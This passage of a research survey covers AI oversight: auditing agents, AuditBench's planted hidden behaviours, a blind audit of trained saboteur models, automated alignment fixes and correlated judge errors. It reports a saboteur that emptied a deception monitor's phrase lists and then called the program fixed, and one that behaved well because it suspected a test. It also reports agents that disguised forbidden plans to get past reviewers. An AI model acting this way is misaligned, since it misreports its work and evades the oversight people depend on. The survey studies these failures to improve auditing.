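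The diary results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so many of the "hacks" may have been due to chance. Significance at α = 0.05 requires 59%, which only 2 of the 184 usable combinations reached. The figures do suggest that choosing a prompt because it worked before gains almost nothing. After a hack, the next model reached 53% in 27% of cases, compared with 24% for all combinations.

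The protocol also doesn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model found the effect again about as often as the original model did on new samples. But about a quarter of the hacks on each task carried over, so the protocol reduces p-hacking without setting a limit like α on what remains.

### Turning a judge's scores into a test

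Developers can also use e-values to monitor agents. Many systems have a verifier, often an LLM judge, that scores an agent's work after each step. A developer might stop the agent when the score falls below a threshold such as 0.3, but the false-alarm rate of such a rule is unknown. Checking after every step raises that rate, because each check is another chance to stop a good run.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, treat the decision as a sequential test. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have produced a correct answer. After step t, the evidence of failure is the ratio

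M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probability densities of the scores so far in failed and successful runs. If both were known exactly, M_t would behave like the gambler's fortune in successful runs, and stopping at 1/α would limit false alarms to α.

Since they aren't known, E-valuator estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. A simple classifier predicts the probability g that a run with these scores will succeed. If π is the overall share of successful runs, then

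M_t ≈ (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 60% of runs succeed. If g has fallen to 0.2, the evidence of failure is 4 × 1.5 = 6, and at 0.1 it is 13.5.

Errors in this estimate could break the guarantee, so E-valuator sets its threshold from a second set of successful runs instead of using 1/α. It records the highest value of M that each run reached and chooses a threshold that very few successful runs would exceed, allowing for the limited number of runs in the set. With the paper's settings, keeping false alarms at 10% requires at least 49 successful runs in this set, and with fewer the method never stops a run.

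Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematical and general questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, they set the limit on false positives at 40%, which is far looser than most users would want.

| Method on HotpotQA | False alarms | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with a fixed cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
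| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The savings from stopping early were modest. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's accuracy while using 84% of the text the agent would have generated. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would do almost as well. On the dataset where it did best, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the text.

POPPER assumes that its judge is right, so if the judge lets irrelevant tests through, POPPER accepts false claims and its limit on false positives no longer holds. E-valuator instead measures how its verifier's scores relate to known outcomes. If those scores are meaningless, its limit on false alarms still holds, but it catches few failures.

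That protection requires ground truth for a few hundred runs that resemble the new ones. If the agent or the kind of task changes, someone has to collect and label runs again. This is easy for mathematics problems with known answers, but the open scientific hypotheses that POPPER is meant for usually have no known answers to calibrate against.

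## Agents that audit AI models for hidden behaviour

Developers also rarely have known answers to check against when they want to find out how an AI model tends to behave. Training can give a model tendencies that nobody intended, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or writing code that only appears to work. Often there is no failed test or complaint to start from, so an auditor has to think of a tendency the model might have and then find prompts that would reveal it.

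If an audit finds nothing, either the model has no hidden behaviour or the auditor missed it. To measure how often auditors miss things, researchers train models with a planted behaviour, so they know what the auditor should find, as with mutants in software testing. In an auditing game, one team plants the behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

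People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an agent from the same state many times to measure how often it succeeds and which tools help.

### Three auditing agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built at Anthropic. The first, an investigator, played the same game as the human teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which help show what the model represents internally as it processes text. In one run, these tools led it to the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, which a further check confirmed.

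The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of individual investigations under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis and sometimes lost track of its own findings during a long run. Bricken and colleagues therefore ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling the investigations helped less than it could have. If they were independent and the outer agent always recognised the right answer, four would find it 43% of the time. The outer agent had many to draw on, so either the investigations tended to miss the same things or the agent didn't always recognise the right answer. Bricken and colleagues also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it might do worse on another model.

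The second agent builds evaluations. Given a written description of one behaviour, it designs, codes and runs a test of how often a model shows that behaviour. Boyer (2025), who presented the work to a reading group, explains that the test must distinguish a model with the behaviour from an ordinary one. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the researchers ran the agent five times on each of ten models, whose behaviours came from a system prompt rather than training.

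The agent's tests distinguished the two kinds of model in 88% of runs, or 44 of 50. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, such as self-promotion and hard-coding the answers that a software test expects. This success rate isn't comparable with the investigator's, because this agent received the hypothesis in advance. It tests for a named behaviour in roughly the way ProbeAgent's sibling tasks test for a suspected error.

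The third agent probes for many behaviours at once by holding hundreds of conversations with the model in parallel and scoring them for signs of problematic behaviour. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but this required a person to read many suspicious transcripts. With only ten behaviours, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 40% to 89%.

One reader of the post objected that the agents had missed some of the most dangerous behaviours, hard-coded test answers and deliberately poor research work. The agents probably missed these because they appear only in particular tasks, while a model that tries to form an emotional bond with users may do so in almost any conversation. A dangerous tendency in a real model may well need a rare trigger too, so agents could miss it for the same reason.

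### Petri and Bloom

Two public tools from Anthropic now do similar work. In Petri, an auditor model expands each short seed instruction into a conversation of several turns with the target model, and an LLM judge scores the transcript on qualities such as how concerning or bizarre the target's behaviour is. Bloom starts from one named behaviour, generates many scenarios in which it could appear, and measures its frequency and severity. Anthropic released Bloom with benchmarks for four behaviours, including self-preservation and a model's bias in favour of itself.

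Anthropic used automated auditors for the system cards (its reports on new models) of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also used one in a joint exercise with OpenAI in mid-2025, when each company ran its own evaluations on the other's public models. Anthropic's later report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work cites such audits of models up to and including Claude Opus 4.5 as evidence that the risk is low.

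*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Petri's auditor often nudged the target towards misbehaviour, sometimes openly. Such a transcript may show what someone can talk a model into, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do by itself. The team's own system, Gram, uses neutral auditors and 17 scenarios about coding and research. In some scenarios, sabotage would help the model preserve itself or gain power. In others, it would help complete a legitimate task in a way the user doesn't want.

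### Fifty-six models with known secrets

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, one model argues against AI regulation when specific laws come up, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

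The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations that display it and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had displayed it. After this training, many models admitted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work gives confession rates of about 51% for the models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations.

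To make auditing harder, the researchers trained every model not to confess to its hidden behaviour. The milder training used only examples of answers that did not confess, while the stronger training also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. The stronger training lowered both confession rates to 2% or less. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

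The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments), excluding tool output, and then had to name ten candidate behaviours. A language model judged whether any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. This is easier than most LLM judging tasks in this field because the judge only has to compare two descriptions. The investigator did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

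| Addition to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The target has to continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
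| Any of these three without the helper | The agent writes the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads the results of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's internal activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the answers. The agent's token limit didn't include this work, so some of the helper's benefit may come from extra computation. But agents also used the tools poorly when they had to operate them alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

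User sampling, in which the audited model writes the user's message, can give an agent a hypothesis to test. Models that favour Anthropic's researchers behave normally with everyone else, so an agent that only chats with them rarely finds anything odd. When one such model wrote the user's message, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. Both models had the milder training against confession.

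Agents often failed to identify a hidden behaviour even when they had good evidence of it. One interpretability tool found features related to competitive programming in a model that hard-codes test answers, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery of the user.

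A tool could also distract the agent from behaviours it would have found alone. Agents given Petri's results found the model's tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the results. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the results. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often, and in half of these runs they were testing ideas taken from Petri. Petri's standard seed instructions mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resemble.

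Success rates varied widely with the kind of training the models had received. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents that had also received the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations that had also received the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

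These success rates measure recall. An agent that names ten candidates and gets one right counts as successful, although a developer would have up to nine wrong leads to investigate. Some of the other nine could be real quirks that the researchers didn't remove from the original Llama model. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

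### A blind test of Anthropic's own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model would detect a model that was trying to harm the company. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to evade an audit, and also included two benign versions.

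Petri ran with its usual settings for such audits, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to classify each of the five models as a saboteur or benign from Petri's reports and transcripts. He got all five right, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

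In one transcript, a model had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for signs of deception and other misbehaviour. The model emptied the lists of phrases that the program searches for, then reported that the program was fixed. The transcript includes these edits, so readers can see the problem without relying on an LLM judge.

Petri's overall report and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but this evidence disappeared in the averages and didn't reach the report. Suppose the judge gives 10 of 2,100 transcripts a score of 9 instead of 2. The average rises by only

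10 × (9 − 2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.03.

Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Ranking transcripts would be easy to automate, but the benign models also produced alarming ones. One benign model, acting as a monitor, wrote a clearly false report. Bowman looked for more examples and found no clear sabotage, so he didn't classify that model as a saboteur.

Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs' scores would have stood out if compared with those of the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less. The two benign models also scored significantly worse than the released model, so an automatic alarm based on that comparison might have flagged them along with all three saboteurs.

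The test is less independent than its blind design suggests, because Anthropic trained the models, built the auditor and supplied the human. Its main weakness, as Treutlein and colleagues say, is that the saboteurs were overt. A model that worked only slightly below its ability would leave much less evidence. *AuditBench* cites an earlier game in which auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

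### Agents that correct known failures

An audit is more useful if someone can correct what it finds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave that job to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did not have to discover the failures. Each run began with a briefing that defined one of ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) or obeying harmful requests in disguise. The briefing also named the benchmarks and the model's starting scores. The procedure was as follows:

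1. Four agents survey earlier research on the failure.
2. Five others work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Monitors, including one that runs on Opus 4.8, read the code. They reject a method if it uses benchmark data, copies answers from a stronger model or differs from its description.
4. The method trains a small open model for about 30 minutes.
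5. A separate program runs the benchmarks and posts the score where all five agents can see it. The agents then start another round, for up to 48 hours.

The work therefore involves little diagnosis. The agents learn from the scores which methods help and don't have to establish why the model misbehaves.

For a benchmark on which the untrained model scores b and the trained model s, with 1 as the best possible score, the share of the gap that the method closes is

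c = (s − b) / (1 − b).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. A method is disqualified if the model becomes clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

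The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains did not generalise in this way when agents optimised a single benchmark.

Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones with Petri. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Because Petri was not used to choose the methods, its results are less affected by selection bias than the benchmark's, although they rely on an LLM judge.

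In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. It optimised the Petri score, and the same kind of audit measured its success, so the 65% could include improvements that exist only in Petri's scenarios.

Of the agents' 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved confirmed cheating, and none of these became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have overlooked tricks that it would use itself.

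### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is not direct

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human participants received $150 an hour.

The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but they never saw its score and couldn't revise it. The agents received a score after every attempt and could build on each other's results. The study therefore compares a first proposal with the outcome of a long search, which gives little information about what the same people would achieve if they could run experiments too.

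The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scores, which biases it upward. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random variation alone would put the highest score, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they don't treat the comparison as direct.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* makes a less careful comparison. It states that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. A similar chart in the paper favours the agents even more, because it compares the average of their *best* ideas with the average of *all* the human ideas. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of scored attempts, or compare only their first proposals.

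### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues think hidden behaviours may be easier to find in models deliberately trained to have them. Training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small part of its internal representations, and these changes can be easy to read. A tendency that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse.

Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had been trained on thousands of documents describing the hidden behaviour and given the milder training against confession. When these models continue raw text, they may reproduce some of what those documents said. A developer who doesn't know about a tendency is unlikely to have trained the model on reports about it.

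Planted behaviours are harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because the researchers trained the models to hide them. A natural tendency may be easy to see once someone looks in the right place. Anthropic's broad auditing agent found unplanted behaviour in Claude 4, including a state the company calls "spiritual bliss" that some conversations drift into. This shows that agents can find natural tendencies, but nobody knows how many they missed.

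The AuditBench results only partly support the view that planted behaviours are good enough for comparing tools, even if the success rates don't carry over to real models. With the milder training against confession, tools that read or change a model's internals raised success on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools made agents slightly worse than plain chat. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which most resembles a future model with a real problem.

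### When the model recognises the test

A model that realises it is being audited could behave well until the audit is over. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs considered this in a scenario where an employee without the necessary authority demanded that it release another AI model outside the company. In its written reasoning, the saboteur asked whether the situation was real or a test, and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, as a well-behaved model would have done, so only its reasoning was incriminating.

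Running more conversations helps against this, but only up to a point. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of suitable situations, recognises a share d of the tests and always behaves well in those. If recognition is independent of the situation, the chance that n test conversations reveal the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − q(1 − d))ⁿ.

If each test that the model doesn't recognise has a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour (q = 1%), an audit of 2,100 tests (n = 2,100) is almost certain to reveal it when the model recognises none of them. The chance is still 88% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, but it falls to 19% if it recognises 99%. Someone also has to notice the one or two revealing transcripts, and Petri's overall report missed two saboteurs that had left several such transcripts.

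Auditors can try to lower d by making tests more realistic, and Gram's neutral auditors should help. A related danger is that training against an audit teaches a model to recognise the audit instead of behaving better. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore reject any method that makes the model recognise tests more often.

This safeguard works only if a model that recognises an audit leaves measurable evidence of having done so. The saboteur wrote down its suspicion, but a model that had learned to conceal its aims might not. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to recognise or evade audits, and they suggest trying both next.

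## Errors that the checking model shares with the model it checks

In several of the systems described so far, one model did the work and also checked it. GPT-5.6 Sol built, reviewed and judged ProbeAgent's tasks, and Opus 4.8 confirmed suspected cheating by agents that themselves ran on Opus 4.8. The worry about this has three steps:

1. Similar models make mistakes on similar items.
2. A checker tends to miss a mistake that it would have made itself.
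3. When a checker approves a similar model's work, the approval is therefore weaker evidence than the checker's average record suggests.

How much weaker depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of the faulty items, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same items. The probability that both miss a fault is

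m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each checker misses 20% of faults (m = 0.2), 4% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, and 12% do when the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5). In the correlated case, each checker misses 60% of the faults that the other missed, compared with 20% if their misses were independent.

Adding more checkers may not help if they miss the same faults. For example, if one faulty item in nine gets past every checker, and each checker misses a random tenth of the others, then each checker misses 20% of faults (m = 0.2) and the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5). About 11% of faults would get past all five of these checkers, compared with 0.03% if their misses were independent. Using fifty such checkers would still let about 11% through.

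The same formula applies when one model writes and another reviews, provided the reviewer misses exactly the mistakes it would have made itself. If each model would get 20% of tasks wrong and the reviewer approves all correct work, 95% of the approved work is correct when the models' errors are independent, and 87% when their correlation is ρ = 0.5.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Multiplying two numbers is much easier than factoring their product, so a checker can confirm a factorisation that it could never have found. Similarly, an agent that runs a program doesn't have to predict its output. The premise should hold best for an LLM judge that has to work out the right answer before it can assess the one it was given.

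### Programs written independently from one specification

Engineers relied on errors being independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The method dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same input about three times in a million.

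In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) used 27 separately written versions of one program to test whether such versions fail independently. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, reports that each version went through a million automated tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

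*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions of the program were extremely reliable, but several failed together substantially more often than expected. The paper also concludes that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of these shared failures.

The experiment covered one programming problem, and rejecting independence doesn't make voting useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the hypothesis as one about the statistical independence of failures, which is only one aspect of the method. But the result does mean that having programmers work separately isn't enough to justify multiplying their programs' failure rates. Language models presumably have more in common than those programmers did, since developers train many of them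 on much the same public text.

### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, but the average was 60%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

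On the second leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs. On Helm, the difference was only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two weak models from the same company.

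Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and two models that both answer such a question correctly count as making the same error. These cases would make up a larger share of the best models' errors, so some of the trend could come from the questions.

The 60% is not a value of ρ, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and says nothing about how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes both into account:

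κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give each option, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Models were only slightly more similar on hard questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

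Both studies also tested models as judges, which bears on the second premise. Kim and colleagues used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge approved a wrong answer whenever it had made the same error. This makes the premise true by construction, but the experiment also measured the effect on scores. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

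For instance, suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on all 20 that the judge gets wrong. On 12 of those 20, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model is right on all 80 and on ten of the other 20, but the judge marks those ten as wrong. On six of the remaining ten, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so it scores 86 instead of 90. The measured difference between the two models is therefore 14 points, while the true difference is 30.

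In a less circular test by Goel and colleagues, nine judge models read answers that 39 models had written to 8,707 questions and decided, without seeing a reference, whether each was right. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models both resemble a good judge and deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

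Goel and colleagues note that their results don't prove that similarity *causes* the higher scores. Proving this would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. The models are also old now, and short factual questions may not represent the work agents do.

### A judge's preference for its own output

Shared errors are easy to confuse with self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, perhaps because the style is familiar. A judge that shares an error would accept the same mistake from anyone. Self-preference can also raise the scores of correct answers, while a shared error only raises the scores of wrong ones.

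Developers can avoid self-preference in the narrow sense by choosing a judge that isn't among the models being compared, but the new judge may still make similar mistakes to those models. Experiments that use a single model family can't separate self-preference from shared errors. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) ran all its agents and judges on one family, and lists as a limitation that it can't distinguish the faults of LLM judging from those of that family.

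Evidence for self-preference is mixed when judges from several model families are compared. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on web-browsing agents with those of human experts. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. A Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successful runs 10.8 points more often. But a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only these three of the 14 such comparisons were statistically significant, so the results are compatible with a small self-preference or none.

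### A fixed judge and changing agents

Li mainly asked what happens when a team keeps the same judge while its agents improve. Teams often decide whether to release a new version of an agent by having a judge score both the old and new versions. Even if the judge hasn't changed, a higher score may not mean a better agent.

The main experiment used patches for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, written by 35 versions of one coding agent that differed in model or settings. Judge models read the problem report and the patch, then decided whether the patch solved the problem without running it. The benchmark's tests supplied the reference verdicts. Li planned to use four judges, but an outage cut off Claude Opus 5.5, so the main analysis covers the other three.

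| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median (range across agents) | Working patches rejected, median |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 22.2% |

The judges accepted failed patches from better agents more often. Among failures on the same tasks, the acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. Li later found the same pattern among eight versions of a different coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 tasks.

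This pattern would be an artifact of the tests if they wrongly rejected more patches from the better agents. Li had GPT-5.5 examine 175 patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, and it agreed with the judges on 23% of them. That share did not rise with the agents' ability, so faulty tests don't seem to explain the pattern. However, GPT-5.5 may share the judges' errors, and no independent engineers have reviewed the patches yet.

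The judges saw only patches, so better agents' confident summaries could not have misled them. When Li added the agent's final message in a randomised experiment, acceptance of failed patches changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Better agents may make subtler mistakes.

Li's data also allow a rough test of whether judges miss the errors that other models make. The judges accepted failed patches much more often on problems that few other agents had solved. The estimated acceptance rate for failed patches was 38 to 48 points higher on a problem that no other agent solved than on one that all of them solved, or about half that after adjusting for the agent and the project. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but the web-browsing tasks showed the opposite, with judges accepting more failures on tasks that other agents had solved. The pattern in coding may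 therefore have more to do with the kind of problem than with errors that models share.

### What happens to rankings

To see how these errors affect a comparison, let θ be the share of an agent's patches that work, a the share of working patches that the judge accepts and w the share of failed patches that it accepts. The judge then passes a share

q = θa + (1 − θ)w

of all the agent's patches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same formula in different notation and notes that q generally differs from θ unless the judge is perfect.

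If a and w were the same for every agent, the judge would make all differences between agents look smaller, because weaker agents have more failed patches that it can accept by mistake. When w rises with ability, stronger agents gain too, which makes the differences look larger. These two errors partly cancel over the whole range of agents, so the judges' rankings of the 35 agents were fairly close to the tests' rankings, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79.

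Two similar versions of an agent have little true difference to shrink, so the bias towards the better agent matters more. In the tests, one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points, a difference well within chance. But GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol scored the new version 8.0 and 9.6 points higher, respectively, and both differences were statistically significant.

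Li compared 20 pairs of versions with each of the three judges. In 11 of the 60 comparisons, the judge led to a different conclusion from the tests. Eight times it indicated a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and three times it missed an improvement that the tests detected. In Li's simulations, a judge whose errors don't depend on the agent disagreed with the tests in about 33% of comparisons, compared with the 18% observed. Six of the eight unconfirmed improvements had positive point estimates in the tests, so the judges mostly made people too confident in upgrades that may well have been real.

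A much worse error occurred in customer service. On a set of retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. The instructions forbid an agent to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o about once in every two successful conversations. GPT-6 Sol mentioned the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

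GPT-6 Sol was arguably right to object, because Claude did break the rule. The reference verdict depended only on whether the database ended up in the right state. This reversal therefore comes at least partly from different criteria for success, and a judge that shared none of the agents' errors could also have produced it.

Correcting the judge's scores seems an obvious remedy. A team could measure a and w on labelled patches from the old version, then solve the formula for the new version's success rate:

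θ = (q − w) / (a − w).

Correcting the new version's score with the old version's a and w can make the comparison worse. Suppose the old version solves 55% of tasks, and the judge accepts 85% of its working patches (a) and 50% of its failed ones (w). The new version solves 60%. The judge still accepts 85% of its working patches, but it accepts 60% of the failed ones because they look better. The judge therefore passes 69% of the old version's patches and 75% of the new version's, and the uncorrected difference of about 6 points is close to the true difference of 5. With the old version's a and w, the corrected estimate for the new version is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.35 = 71%, which is 16 points above the old version.

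In Li's data, this correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by a − w, which was typically only 0.19 to 0.38 because the judges separated working from failed patches poorly. Dividing by a number that small multiplies every other error by roughly three to five.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

A team can instead have people label some of the new version's own outputs and use those labels to correct the judge's pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and on 200 of them that people also labelled, its pass rate is 5 percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is then 75%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but its margin of error depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels.

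Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels this can save. If c is the correlation between verdicts and labels, the judge makes each label worth at most

1 / (1 − c²)

labels without a judge, however many outputs it scores. They prove that c² can't exceed 1/2 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, though at least half the time. Under those conditions, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

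The limit arises because a judge only as accurate as the model makes as many errors as there are wrong answers to find. For example, if a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, a judge of the same accuracy also makes 100 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones, which gives c² = 0.44 and makes each label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If it instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, each label is worth only 1.25. In both cases, half of the answers the judge rejects are right.

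The proof assumes that the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, that the labelled items are drawn at random, and that the corrections are right on average. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, at least for the standard correction method. The limit no longer applies if checking is much easier than doing the task, or if a strong judge assesses a weak model. In their experiments, yes-or-no judges saved more than half the labels only when they were leading models judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

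In practice, the judge can save far fewer labels. When Li simulated comparisons of two versions with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge reduced the width of the 95% interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points. Labelling about 10% more tasks would have reduced it by the same amount.

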